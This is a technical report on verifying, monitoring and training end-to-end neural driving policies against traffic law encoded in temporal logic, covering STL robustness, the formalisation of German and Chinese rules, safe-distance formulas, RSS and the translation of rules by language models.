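# Verifying learned end-to-end policies against formally specified codes of conduct

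## What a learned driver is, and what checking it against rules involves

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that takes in readings from a car's cameras and other sensors and outputs the car's next movement. Engineers train it, mostly on recordings of people driving, rather than writing instructions for it. The result is a huge array of numbers (the network's "weights") in which no one can point to a rule about red lights. Traffic law is a written code of conduct, and researchers have translated parts of it into formulas that a computer can evaluate. Checking the policy against such formulas, or making it obey them, is harder than checking a hand-written program.

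A "policy" is any function that maps what a system observes to what it does next. The "ego vehicle" is the car whose behaviour is being checked.

### How the network comes to drive

The policy receives new sensor data many times a second. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting European approval of its driver-assistance system FSD (Supervised), lists eight cameras with a 360-degree view, plus motion sensors and satellite positioning. Other policies also take in laser and radar readings, a detailed map, or a route instruction such as "turn left". The network passes these inputs through many layers of arithmetic and outputs either a control command (how much to steer and brake) or a trajectory, which is a list of positions the car should reach at given times over the next few seconds. If the output is a trajectory, a separate controller turns it into steering and braking.

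The basic way to train such a network is imitation: engineers feed it recorded sensor data, compare its output with what the human driver did, and adjust the weights to shrink the difference. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of plain imitation. The first is that the same view of a junction calls for different actions depending on where the car is going, so developers began to supply the route command as an extra input. The second is harder to fix. Once the car strays a little from the line a human would have taken, it is in a situation that the recordings hardly cover, and its errors compound. One response is reinforcement learning, in which the policy practises and receives rewards or penalties for the results. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) mentions an upgraded reinforcement learning stage in the version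 of FSD (Supervised) that it launched in April.

Traffic law influences this procedure only indirectly, through the habits of the recorded drivers or through whatever the engineers chose to penalise. Tesla lists a good grasp of traffic rules and signals among the "natural emergent properties" of learning from people. People also speed, and one of the exemptions Tesla requests would let the system exceed the detected speed limit to suit the surrounding traffic. Tesla says its way of generating trajectories is incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations".

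### The modular alternative

A modular system splits the work into parts that exchange readable messages. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, in this way. A perception module turns sensor readings into a description of the scene. A planning module predicts what other cars, pedestrians and traffic lights will do and computes a trajectory. A control module converts the trajectory into commands. An engineer can give the planner a rule directly, for instance by making it discard every candidate trajectory that crosses the stop line on red, and an auditor can check the code for that rule.

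Sun and colleagues treated Apollo's planning and control modules as black boxes. They inserted two modules of their own, which intercept the messages, compare them with a specification and change them where necessary. The check therefore depends more on readable messages than on a readable planner.

An end-to-end policy that outputs a trajectory shows where the car is about to go. Such a check also needs facts about the scene, such as the colour of the traffic light, the position of the pedestrian and the distance to the stop line. If the network computes these at all, it encodes them internally in no agreed format, so they have to come from another source.

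Developers accept this loss because modular systems also have problems. Guan and colleagues point out that a perception module may score well on object detection in ways that hardly matter for planning, and that the messages between modules leave out information the sensors captured. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, started with many specialised modules and now speaks of "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale.

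### Who drives end to end

Tesla and Wayve, a London company that supplies carmakers, both describe their systems as end-to-end. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI software: "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Gradients are the signals that correct the network during training, so a steering error also adjusts the part that processes pixels. When Wayve (2026) announced a $1.2 billion funding round in February, it planned commercial robotaxi trials that year and supervised driving software in consumer cars from 2027. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) adds a third developer, Waabi.

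NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, combines the two designs by running an end-to-end network for the core driving in parallel with a conventional safety system. The company has also released NVIDIA Alpamayo 2 Super, an open model with 34 billion parameters that generates a written chain of reasoning as well as a trajectory. The reasoning is readable, but it is another output of the network, so a verifier still has to test whether the trajectory follows from it.

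Waymo places itself in neither camp. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained end to end that also outputs structured descriptions of objects and roads, which a separate onboard layer can use to validate each trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this extra layer "non-negotiable", and Srikanth Thirumalai, a vice president at the company, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met its safety bar. Waymo has an interest in saying so, since a high bar favours the firm with the longest record, as Axios also observes. The gap between the camps may also be narrower than their rhetoric suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* cites EMMA, a Waymo research model that maps raw camera data directly to trajectories, though its developers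 reported obstacles to using it on the road.

Part of the disagreement is over what "end-to-end" means. Guan and colleagues count a system as end-to-end if its training aims at the final driving behaviour, however much intermediate structure it keeps. From here on, this report uses the stricter sense, in which one network turns raw sensor data into a trajectory or command with no hand-written decision rules inside. Such a system is harder to check against rules, though intermediate outputs help less than one might hope. In Waymo's design, the parts of the model also pass each other "embeddings", lists of numbers with no fixed human meaning, so a correct label "red light" among the outputs does not establish that the trajectory depends on it.

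### From a drive to a formula

A policy on the road runs in a closed loop, meaning that each action changes what the sensors register next. If the car brakes, for example, the car behind it brakes too. An open-loop test replays a recorded drive and checks what the policy would have done. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay where the traffic does not react to the car. Many traffic rules concern interaction, such as giving way or merging, and an open-loop test cannot show whether a car follows them.

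What a closed-loop run leaves behind is a trace, the sequence of states of the ego vehicle and its surroundings. A trace can also be a prediction, put together from a planned trajectory and a forecast of the traffic. Sun and colleagues give a small example of that kind, in which a car approaches a junction as the light changes:

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance to stop line (m) | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
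| 0 | 7.01 | 44.00 | green |
| 2 | 6.13 | 30.66 | yellow |
| 4 | 5.44 | 19.17 | yellow |
| 6 | 5.09 | 8.15 | yellow |
| 8 | 3.89 | −0.75 | red |

A predicate is a basic statement that is true or false at one moment of the trace: "the light is red", "the speed is below 4 m/s". The last row makes both of these true, and the negative distance means that the car is past the line. Did it cross on red? The table cannot settle that, because the crossing and the change of light both fall between the sixth and the eighth second. (Real planned trajectories contain hundreds of points, which narrows such gaps without closing them.)

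A specification is a code of conduct, or part of one, in the form of formulas over predicates. "And", "or", "not" and "if … then" combine predicates at a single moment. Rules of the road also concern order and duration, and for those one needs temporal operators:

- "Always" (written G or □): the car always stays below the speed limit.
- "Eventually" (F or ◇): the car eventually reaches its destination.
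- "Until" (U): the car keeps slowing down until the pedestrian has reached the pavement.
- "Next" (X): if the light is red at this time step, the car is braking at the next one.

*Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, reviews the logics that researchers have built from these operators. The oldest of the three in common use is linear temporal logic (LTL), which deals only with the order of events. One of the paper's examples, in words, is G(pedestrian on road → (slowing down U pedestrian on pavement)), which means that at all times, if a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until the pedestrian is on the pavement. LTL doesn't measure time, so a car that must "eventually" stop can satisfy that requirement by stopping an hour later.

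Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time bounds to the operators, so (slowing down) U[0,5] (stopped) requires the car to slow down and stop within five seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the bounds and builds its predicates from real-valued measurements. The speed limit becomes G[0,T] (v(t) < vmax), where v(t) is the speed at time t, vmax is the limit and T is the length of the scenario. Mehdipour and colleagues found STL to be the preferred logic for rules of the road. Sun and colleagues use a language based on STL, with 17 variables and 16 functions for driving, including the state of the fog lamps and the distance to the next junction.

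The term "safety specification" misleads newcomers because in formal methods it means any formula requiring that some undesired thing never happen, whether or not anyone could get hurt. Mehdipour and colleagues note that "Stay in lane at all times" is a safety specification, although changing lanes is often safe.

### Measuring how well a trace complies

A yes or no is often too little information. A car that passes a cyclist with two metres to spare and one that misses by a centimetre may both satisfy the same formula. STL therefore comes with a second reading, called robustness, which assigns each formula a number on each trace: positive if the trace satisfies the formula, negative if it violates it, and larger in size the further the trace is from the boundary. The definition is recursive. It starts from the predicates and works outwards:

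- For a predicate such as "speed < 90", robustness at a given moment is the margin, 90 minus the speed. For "speed > 90" it is the speed minus 90.
- For "not φ", take the robustness of φ and change its sign.
- For "φ and ψ", take the smaller of the two values; for "φ or ψ", the larger.
- For "always φ", take the minimum of φ's robustness over all moments in the interval; for "eventually φ", the maximum.
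- For "φ until ψ", consider each moment at which ψ might take over. Take the smaller of ψ's robustness then and the lowest robustness of φ up to then, and keep the best result over all such moments.

"Always" behaves like a long chain of "and", so both use the minimum. The minimum for "always" also follows from the other clauses, since "always φ" means "not eventually not φ", and the two changes of sign turn the maximum for "eventually" into a minimum.

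If the rule is "the speed is always below 90 km/h" and a drive has recorded speeds of 62, 85 and 71, the margins are 28, 5 and 19. The smallest margin is 5, so the trace has robustness 5. If the car had peaked at 93, the robustness would be −3. In the junction example, "always below 8 m/s" has robustness 0.99, from the first row, where the car is fastest. "Eventually below 4 m/s" has robustness 0.11, from the last row. The two rules joined by "and" have robustness 0.11, the smaller of the two values.

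Because "always" keeps only the worst moment, a car that reaches 95 for one second and a car that stays at 95 for ten minutes both score −5. The choice of unit can also affect the result. A margin of 5 km/h is 1.39 m/s, so when "and" joins a speed rule to a distance rule, the unit can determine which rule sets the score. Some predicates have no natural margin. Under the definition in *REDriver*, an equality such as "the light is red" scores zero when true and a negative number when false. In the example trace, yellow is coded as 0, green as 1 and red as 2. Using these codes directly in the definition would make green closer to red than yellow is.

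### Five things to do with a specification

Given a policy and a specification, one can try to prove that the policy complies, search for violations, monitor the policy as it drives, override its actions, or train it to comply. These tasks need different materials and have different criteria for success.

Verification needs a mathematical model of everything in the loop: the network with all its weights, the physics of the car, the possible behaviour of other traffic, and the range of inputs the sensors might deliver. If the proof succeeds, every behaviour in the stated set satisfies the specification, including those nobody has ever tested. Companies usually mean much less by proof. When Waymo writes that safety should be "proven, not just promised", it means evidence from driving, simulation and evaluation. Tesla similarly reports a pass rate of 98.9% over 6,974 roundabout tests in Europe,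 with no safety-critical events. Such figures help estimate how often things go wrong, but a formula that begins with "always" fails on a single counterexample. The hard part of verifying an end-to-end policy is specifying its input. A modular planner may receive a few dozen numbers, so a specification can refer to "every distance between 0 and 100 metres". An end-to-end policy receives images, and somebody would have to define mathematically which arrays of pixels count as a red light ahead.

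Falsification instead looks for a trace with negative robustness. It needs a simulator that runs the policy in a closed loop, but it doesn't need the policy's weights. The search program varies the scenario, such as when the car in front brakes, and uses robustness to choose what to try next. If making that car brake earlier lowers robustness from 5 to 2, making it brake earlier still may lower it below zero. The predicates can be evaluated directly from the simulator's state, which includes facts such as whether the light is red. A successful search produces a concrete drive in which the policy breaks the rule, which refutes any claim that the policy always complies in that simulator. Whether a real car would do the same depends on how faithful the simulation is. A search that finds nothing may have missed a violation, and Waymo, which simulates on an enormous scale, concedes that finding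 every edge case is impossible.

A monitor evaluates the specification on live data during the drive. It checks either what has just happened or, as Sun and colleagues do, the planned trajectory together with a forecast of the traffic, so that it can warn of a violation before it happens. It needs no model of the network, but it needs its own way of turning sensor readings into predicates, and a monitor that misclassifies a red light as green will approve the wrong behaviour. Sun and colleagues assume accurate sensor data. Even a correct verdict applies only to the current drive, and a monitor alone cannot prevent a violation.

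Overriding adds the power to intervene. Older systems that do this mostly apply the emergency brake. Sun and colleagues instead repair the trajectory, looking for the change that most improves robustness relative to its size. A shield comes with a proof that no unsafe action can get through as long as its model of the world holds. A guard replaces actions according to explicit rules but has no such proof, so evidence for it has to come from counting violations with and without it. Waymo's validation layer checks trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws, but Waymo describes the layer as itself AI-based, so much the same questions apply to it as to the driver.

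Training with the specification requires access to the weights and a way to turn the formula into a penalty or reward. Robustness suits this because it rises gradually as behaviour improves. Mehdipour and colleagues cite several attempts, including networks that predict trajectories with STL rules built into their training. Waymo runs an automated critic that flags breaches of traffic law, among other faults, and uses this kind of feedback in reinforcement learning. If the training works, the policy breaks the rule less often in the situations where someone has measured it. The rule still can't be located in any particular part of the network, and checking how the policy behaves in other situations still requires proof, search or monitoring.

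## Writing traffic law as temporal-logic formulas

Monitoring, falsification and the other tasks all start from a specification. German law requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front. A formula has to define that distance in metres and determine whether a driver breaks the rule when another car cuts into the gap. Statutes and courts settle some of these questions, and the people who write the formulas decide the rest, often by choosing a number.

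### Four steps from statute to formula

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger et al., 2020) translates nine rules for German motorways into metric temporal logic (MTL), a temporal logic with time bounds, using a four-step process.

They began by collecting the legal sources on each rule: the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, on which many countries base their own law, court decisions, and advice from lawyers. Case law can change what a rule covers. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020), which formalises a similar set of German rules, points out that the StVO never defines overtaking. Earlier researchers had taken it to mean changing lane, passing and moving back. German courts count the passing alone, so a car that stays in the right-hand lane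 throughout can still overtake illegally.

The second step is to restate the rule in plain but exact language, including the situations in which it applies. One paragraph of law may become several rules. Section 4(1) of the StVO, for example, covers both the distance to the car in front and braking for no good reason. Lawyers can compare the restatement with the law, and it is the last version most of them can read.

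The next step defines the predicates. The map divides the road into lanelets, which are short segments with a left and a right edge, and chains of lanelets make up lanes. Two vehicles are "in the same lane" if their outlines touch at least one common lane. A vehicle is "in congestion" if at least three vehicles ahead in its lane are moving at 10 km/h or less. Other rules can reuse these definitions. The fourth step joins the predicates with logical and temporal operators into a formula that matches the restated sentence.

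### The safe-distance rule

The restated distance rule, which bears the label R_G1, requires the ego vehicle to stay far enough behind every vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if one of them stops suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the ego vehicle has a fixed time to restore it. With shortened names, and with the three seconds that the researchers allowed, the formula is:

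```
G( same_lane(ego, other) ∧ ahead(other, ego)
   ∧ ¬O[0,3]( cut_in(other, ego) ∧ P(¬cut_in(other, ego)) )
   → safe_distance(ego, other) )
```

Two of the operators refer to the past. O[0,3] means "at least once in the last three seconds", and P means "at the previous time step". The predicate cut_in is true while the other vehicle straddles the ego vehicle's lane and another lane, and is pointing towards the ego vehicle's lane. "Cutting in now, but not at the previous step" is therefore true only when the manoeuvre starts, and the middle line switches the rule off for three seconds from that moment. Without P, every further time step of the manoeuvre would restart the three seconds.

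The formula's exemption is slightly broader than the sentence's, because it covers any driver whom another car has just cut in front of, not only one whose gap became too short because of that car. If a car moves in with plenty of room and the ego vehicle then accelerates up to its bumper, the rule still doesn't apply until the three seconds have passed.

The predicate safe_distance compares the actual gap with a minimum:

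d = v_ego² / (2·a_ego) − v_other² / (2·a_other) + v_ego·t

The first term is the distance the ego vehicle needs to stop from speed v_ego at deceleration a_ego. The second is the distance the vehicle in front needs to stop from its own speed at deceleration a_other. The third is the distance the ego vehicle covers during its reaction time t. Maierhofer and colleagues set a_ego to 10 m/s², a_other to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds.

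Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 36 m/s (about 130 km/h) behind a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The ego vehicle needs 1296/20 = 64.8 m to brake to a stop, and the lead car needs 900/21 = 42.9 m. The ego vehicle also travels 36 × 0.3 = 10.8 m during its 0.3-second reaction time. The required gap is therefore 64.8 − 42.9 + 10.8, or about 32.7 m. With a reaction time of one second, it is 57.9 m.

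| Reaction time | Ego at 36 m/s, other at 30 m/s | Both at 36 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 32.7 m | 13.9 m |
| 1 s | 57.9 m | 39.1 m |

A driver who follows at 45 m in the first situation obeys the rule under one constant and breaks it under the other, and section 4(1) does not settle which is right. A reaction time of 0.3 s is plausible for a computer but very short for a person. A deceleration of 10 m/s² needs good tyres and a dry road.

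### How human drivers score

Maierhofer and colleagues tested the formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Each recording lasts several seconds, and almost all come from highD, a collection of drone footage of German motorways.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.92% |
| Speed limits | 77.92% |
| No abrupt braking without reason | 94.93% |
| No driving faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
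| No impeding the traffic flow | 99.79% |
| No stopping; no reversing or U-turns; emergency lane in congestion | 100% each |
| All evaluated rules together | 36.56% |

The perfect scores carry little information, since no vehicle in the recordings stopped, turned around or met the conditions for an emergency lane. The researchers left out the ninth rule, on vehicles entering from a ramp, because the recordings contained no ramps.

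The total is low because most vehicles broke a rule, though few broke more than one. The shares of vehicles that broke each rule add up to 65.3%, and 63.4% broke at least one, so fewer than 2% can have broken more than one. Drivers who followed too closely rarely also drove too fast, perhaps because a car stuck behind another has little room to speed. The constants were not strict, since they allow a gap of 13.9 m at 130 km/h, and a longer reaction time could only have raised the number of offenders.

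The measured violation rate also depends on how violations are counted. R_G1 begins with "always", so one bad instant marks a vehicle as a violator for the whole recording. Esterle and colleagues instead measured the share of time drivers were too close. With a reaction time of one second, they got about 8% on a German merging stretch and 4% on a Chinese one. They also found many more violations than an earlier study of the same rule, which they attributed to that study leaving out reaction time.

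An end-to-end policy that imitated the drivers in the German footage perfectly would fail the distance rule more than a third of the time.

### Junctions

Traffic rules are easier to formalise for motorways than for the rest of the road network. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) cites German figures for 2019 in which mistakes over priority caused 17.6% of car accidents and turning, reversing or pulling out caused another 18.9%, compared with 16.1% for following too closely. The paper formalises five rules, covering stop signs, traffic lights, "right before left", priority signs and left turns.

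Right of way is hard to express because it is a relation between two vehicles that depends on the signs each faces and where each is going. The researchers reduced it to a comparison of numbers. A stop sign gives a vehicle priority 1, a give-way sign 2, no sign 3, and a priority road 4 or 5 depending on the direction of travel. The vehicle with the higher number goes first. The other may enter the junction only if it does not "endanger" the first, a term the researchers also defined numerically. A vehicle endangers another if it is up to 15 m ahead and makes the other brake at 1 m/s² or more. It also endangers the other if it is in the area where their paths cross less than a second before the other arrives, or less than half a second after the other has left.

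To keep the task manageable, the researchers wrote rules that leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trams and police officers directing traffic, and they assumed that the ego vehicle has a clear view of the whole junction. Those are large omissions for city driving, and the researchers list pedestrians and cyclists as future work.

The evaluation of the rules covered more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users. At two real junctions with signs, almost everyone respected priority and gave way when turning left. About 90% complied with the stop-sign rule, but most of the recorded vehicles never passed a stop sign and so complied automatically. Drivers who did pass one often rolled through slowly or stopped on the line or just beyond it, whereas the formula requires three seconds at a standstill within a metre before the line. In simulated traffic with randomly behaving vehicles, about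 18% broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late.

### A traffic-light article as code

Article 38 of China's road traffic regulations covers traffic lights. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) codes it in the STL-based language that the same group later used in *REDriver*. The table paraphrases both versions. Distances are in the simulator's map units, and the code counts time in steps.

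| Light | Article 38 | The code |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Vehicles may pass, but turning vehicles must not hinder traffic going straight or pedestrians who are crossing. | If the stop line or junction is within 2 units and nobody with priority is ahead, the car exceeds 0.5 km/h within 2 steps. |
| Yellow | Vehicles that have crossed the stop line may continue. | If the car is at the line, it exceeds 0.5 km/h within 2 steps. If the line is ahead and within 3.5 units, the car drops below 0.5 km/h within 3 steps. |
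| Red | Vehicles must not pass, but those turning right may do so if they hinder nobody. | If the line or junction is within 2 units and the car is not turning right, it drops below 0.5 km/h within 3 steps. If it is turning right and nobody with priority is ahead, it exceeds 0.5 km/h within 2 steps. |

Article 38 contains no time limits. Sun and colleagues say that they added them because a test needs a definite answer, and that users can change them. A larger departure from the text is that their formula requires drivers to go on green, whereas the article says only that they "may". In one of their simulations, a car stayed behind a stationary vehicle when the light turned green, and they recorded this as a violation of Article 38, although the article's wording did not require the car to go.

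The opposite happened to the duty not to hinder others. In the code, the presence of somebody with priority cancels the obligation to move but does not forbid moving. A car that turns on green and cuts off a pedestrian therefore does not violate the green-light formula, though it may violate other articles.

The Chinese yellow-light rule also differs from its German counterpart by ignoring speed. In the German version, Maierhofer and colleagues forbid crossing on yellow only if the car can stop before the junction without braking harder than 4 m/s². Stopping at that rate from 50 km/h takes about 24 m. Under the Chinese rule, a car travelling at 50 km/h must stop if the line is three units away when the light changes, but it has no duty to start braking if the line is ten units away.

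Sun and colleagues went through all the regulations and counted 60 rules that constrain an automated car. Their language could express 57 of them, and the other three were too vague to formalize. The simulator could test 24. Most of the untestable rules involved things the simulator lacked, such as railway crossings and arrow-shaped traffic lights. None of the 12 motorway rules were testable.

However, "could express" is a modest claim. For Article 52, on junctions without lights, the formula makes the car wait until a variable called PriorityNPCAhead is false. The formula is short because it leaves out the difficult part, which is determining who has priority under the law. The program that computes the variable does this, so a reader who checks only the formula will not see how it is done.

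### Proofs about the rules themselves

A formula can also be mathematically wrong. The safe-distance formula compares the points at which two cars come to rest. That is enough if the car in front can brake at least as hard as the one behind, as Maierhofer and colleagues assume, but it can fail otherwise. For example, ignoring reaction time, a car at 36 m/s that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 64.8 m to stop, and a car at 20 m/s that brakes at only 5 m/s² needs 40 m. If the first car starts 25 m behind the second, then by the formula they stop 20 cm apart. But the rear car is faster for the first 3.2 seconds and gains 25.6 m in that time, so it hits the front car before either stops.

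Albert Rizaldi, Matthias Althoff and colleagues guarded against such errors with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the previous ones. They first used it to formalise parts of the Vienna Convention. They then defined a safe distance, proved that it rules out a collision, and proved that their checking program applies the definition correctly. They later used the same definition in a rule for overtaking.

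The proof shows that the algebra and the program are correct, but it assumes the braking model, and no theorem can establish that a court would accept the resulting distance as "sufficient". *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) also describes the guarantee as conditional: if the vehicle's model follows the rules, certain bad outcomes cannot occur under the stated assumptions. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the method requires defining many basic concepts, suits only some kinds of rule, and becomes far harder for complex manoeuvres.

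Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) avoids the problem of translation by starting from physics. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in 2017 as a code of conduct for automated cars. Its following distance resembles the one above but is more cautious, because it supposes that the car behind might be accelerating during its reaction time:

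d = v·t + ½·a_acc·t² + (v + a_acc·t)² / (2·a_min) − v_front² / (2·a_max)

Here v is the speed of the car behind, a_acc is the most it might accelerate during the reaction time t, a_min is the least it will then brake, and a_max is the most the car in front might brake. With the German constants and an acceleration of 5 m/s², the car at 36 m/s has to keep a distance of 38.5 m instead of 32.7 m. Other rules cover sideways distance, right of way and limited visibility.

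The accompanying proof shows that no collisions happen if every road user follows the rules. It assumes that nobody brakes or accelerates outside the stated limits, that each car reacts within time t, and that each knows where the others are and how fast they are moving. The braking assumption can fail on ice, and the last assumption can fail if a camera misses a motorcycle. A car that follows the rules can still be hit by a road user who doesn't, though under RSS the car would not be to blame.

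Maierhofer and colleagues object that RSS has no legal basis, since its rules do not come from any national law. A policy could satisfy every RSS formula and still illegally pass on the right on a German motorway. RSS does define minimum safe distances, which statutes leave open, and researchers have written those distance rules in STL.

### Translation by language models

Writing the formulas by hand is slow, and every country and every amendment requires new ones. Language models are an obvious way to save labour. Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) made an early attempt in *TR2MTL*. They assembled 50 traffic rules with hand-written MTL formulas, showed a model two examples, and asked it to translate the others. GPT-4, long since overtaken by newer models, got 72.91% right when the examples spelled out the reasoning step by step, and 43.75% when they gave only the rule and the answer.

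Every formula that GPT-4 produced in the step-by-step runs was grammatical. The most common mistakes were wrong logical connectives, followed by wrong predicates. For example, one rule applies "at roundabouts and crossroads", which has to be "or" in logic because no car is at both. Only the GPT models got this right. Such errors are dangerous because the formula looks correct, but with "and" the rule would never apply, so every car would comply with it.

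The test also left out some of the hardest work, because the researchers replaced vague phrases with definite ones before giving the models the rules. The StVO allows drivers to go only as fast as they can while keeping constant control of the vehicle. The researchers changed this to "speed less than max_speed_limit", which a driver could satisfy on an icy road while going too fast to stay in control.

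More recent work has moved away from formulas. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to write driving requirements in words. They split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and labelled each with the features of the scenes it applies to, such as "T-intersection", from a catalogue of 227. A provision applies to a scene if the scene has all the features in the provision's label. The model then sorts the applicable provisions into things the car must do and must not do.

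With the catalogue, the model scored 0.733 for duties and 0.772 for prohibitions on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how many words the output shares with requirements written by people. Without it, the model scored 0.234 and 0.152. Shared words are a weak measure of legal accuracy, since a long requirement that lacks its "unless" clause would score almost as well as a complete one. Jian and colleagues also used the requirements to monitor 20 automated driving systems at a Chinese competition, where experts confirmed the violations that the monitor reported. This is better evidence, but it doesn't cover violations that the monitor missed.

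Neither study shows what the strongest current models can do, and those models are probably much more accurate. But both studies scored their models against an answer key that people wrote, and no such key exists for a newly translated law.

### Checking that a formula means what the law says

Lawyers can read the restated sentence, and Maierhofer and colleagues had help from the Robotics Law Research Center in Würzburg. But most lawyers can't check how the sentence is translated into a formula, and mistakes get through. The 2020 motorway paper defines "unnecessary braking" in the form "if the car is decelerating, then …". In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so the printed definition applies to every car that isn't decelerating, and a car at constant speed would break the rule against unnecessary braking. The intended form was clearly "the car is decelerating,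 and …", and the software must have used a different version from the printed one, since 94.93% of vehicles passed the test.

The yellow-light rule from 2022 has a subtler flaw. Its formula forbids crossing only if stopping has been possible at every moment since the light turned yellow. A driver doing 50 km/h, 60 m from the junction when the light changes, could stop comfortably. If the driver carries on, stopping within the 4 m/s² limit becomes impossible about 24 m from the junction. From then on the formula no longer forbids crossing, even though the driver could have stopped earlier. The restated sentence uses the phrase "can come to a standstill" without specifying when this must be true, so a lawyer could approve it without noticing the flaw.

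Running the rules on recorded traffic catches some errors. Esterle and colleagues found mistakes in their predicates this way, and they suggest that a violation rate near 100% probably points to a faulty formula. This check can expose rules that are too strict, as it would have with the printed braking rule, but a rule that is too lenient raises no alarms, so the results look the same as those for good driving. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore also built small scenes by hand for every rule, with some vehicles that obey it and some that break it, but these scenes catch only the mistakes that the builder thinks of.

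Wan and colleagues wrote a Chinese rule against changing lanes twice in a row both as an MTL formula and as a state machine, a diagram of situations ("has recently moved left") with arrows for the events that lead from one to the next. They took the rule to mean two changes in the same direction within ten seconds. They then used a model checker, a program that works through every possible sequence of events up to a given length, to compare the two versions. The check covered 25 seconds of driving in one-second steps, or 16,666,625 states, and found no disagreement.

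A simpler formula, which forbids a change to the left within ten seconds of a previous one, does not match the state machine, although it looks like a faithful translation. The checker found a counterexample in which a car moves left, then right, then left again. The state machine allows this because the two moves to the left are not consecutive, but the second one violates the formula.

Two versions can still agree and both be wrong, because the same people wrote them from the same reading of the law. For example, the Chinese formula and its state machine both use ten seconds, so comparing them cannot show whether ten is the right number. Wan and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees the state machine is right, but argue that a diagram is at least easy to compare with the original rule. For a similar purpose, *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves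 and Schwammberger, 2022) turns rules of the British Highway Code into flow charts before turning them into automata with clocks. It leaves quantities such as the size of a safe gap to be specified later.

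## Vague terms, exceptions and conflicts between rules

Even a correct formula can fail to match the law. Police in California once stopped a Google self-driving car for doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue of traffic behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety. The drive would have satisfied a formula for the speed limit with a robustness of 11 mph. The police relied on a different rule, which forbids driving so slowly as to block "the normal and reasonable movement of traffic", and the car's speed alone does not determine whether it has broken that rule.

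Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids any behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic, or may do so. In a 2017 study of what Dutch traffic law would require of a self-driving car, Henry Prakken, a researcher in AI and law, explains that this clause covers dangerous driving that no specific rule mentions. He adds that it also overrides specific rules when following them would cause danger. A specification that contains only the specific rules will therefore pass some unlawful drives and fail some lawful ones.

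### Vague terms

German law forbids sharp braking without a good reason. A formula has to replace "good reason" with a list of specific reasons, such as a slowing car ahead or a red light. A driver who brakes sharply for a mattress on the road has a good reason that may not be on the list. Adding "any object ahead" would cover the mattress, but it would also permit sharp braking for a plastic bag.

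Legal theorists call this "open texture". *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on formal verification in legal AI, accepts that an open-textured rule may have no single correct formalisation, but argues that much legal practice is determinate once the facts and their similarity to earlier cases are settled. That is probably true of most driving, since no interpretation is needed to judge a car that stops at a red light on an empty road.

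When a rule is vague, whoever formalizes it has to choose an interpretation. Article 42 of the Chinese traffic regulations tells drivers to pass a flashing yellow light "after confirming safety". Sun and colleagues encoded one interpretation and let users add conditions, such as one about pedestrians ahead. Two users could therefore test the same car against "Article 42" and get opposite verdicts.

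One can also leave the vague term inside a predicate, as Sun and colleagues did with priority at junctions. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, start from a formula in which the British Highway Code's "safe gap" is either present or absent. Their own spatial logic can give the predicate some content by describing a free stretch of road of a given length, but someone still has to choose the length.

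Sun and colleagues could not formalise Article 65, which requires drivers to obey the instructions of ferry staff, because they judged it too vague for their language. The wording is fairly clear, but the rule does not specify what drivers must do. Staff decide that on the spot and signal it with a shout or a wave of the arm. Prakken writes a similar Dutch duty as "if an authorised official indicates to do X, do X", but a language with a fixed list of predicates cannot express an X that could be any instruction. An end-to-end policy might learn from recordings to follow a waving arm, but a checker that cannot express the instruction could not confirm that the policy had learned to do so.

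### Exceptions

Dutch drivers must keep as far to the right as possible. Another article lifts this duty in motorway traffic jams, and police officers can direct drivers elsewhere. Prakken describes two ways to encode rules with exceptions like these. The first keeps the rules separate and states which has priority. The second writes the exceptions into the rule itself, as in "if driving on a public road, and no exception applies, keep right", followed by a complete list of exceptions. He suggests writing the law in the first form, which resembles the statute, and having a program convert it into the second, which makes it easier to link a car's behaviour to a particular rule.

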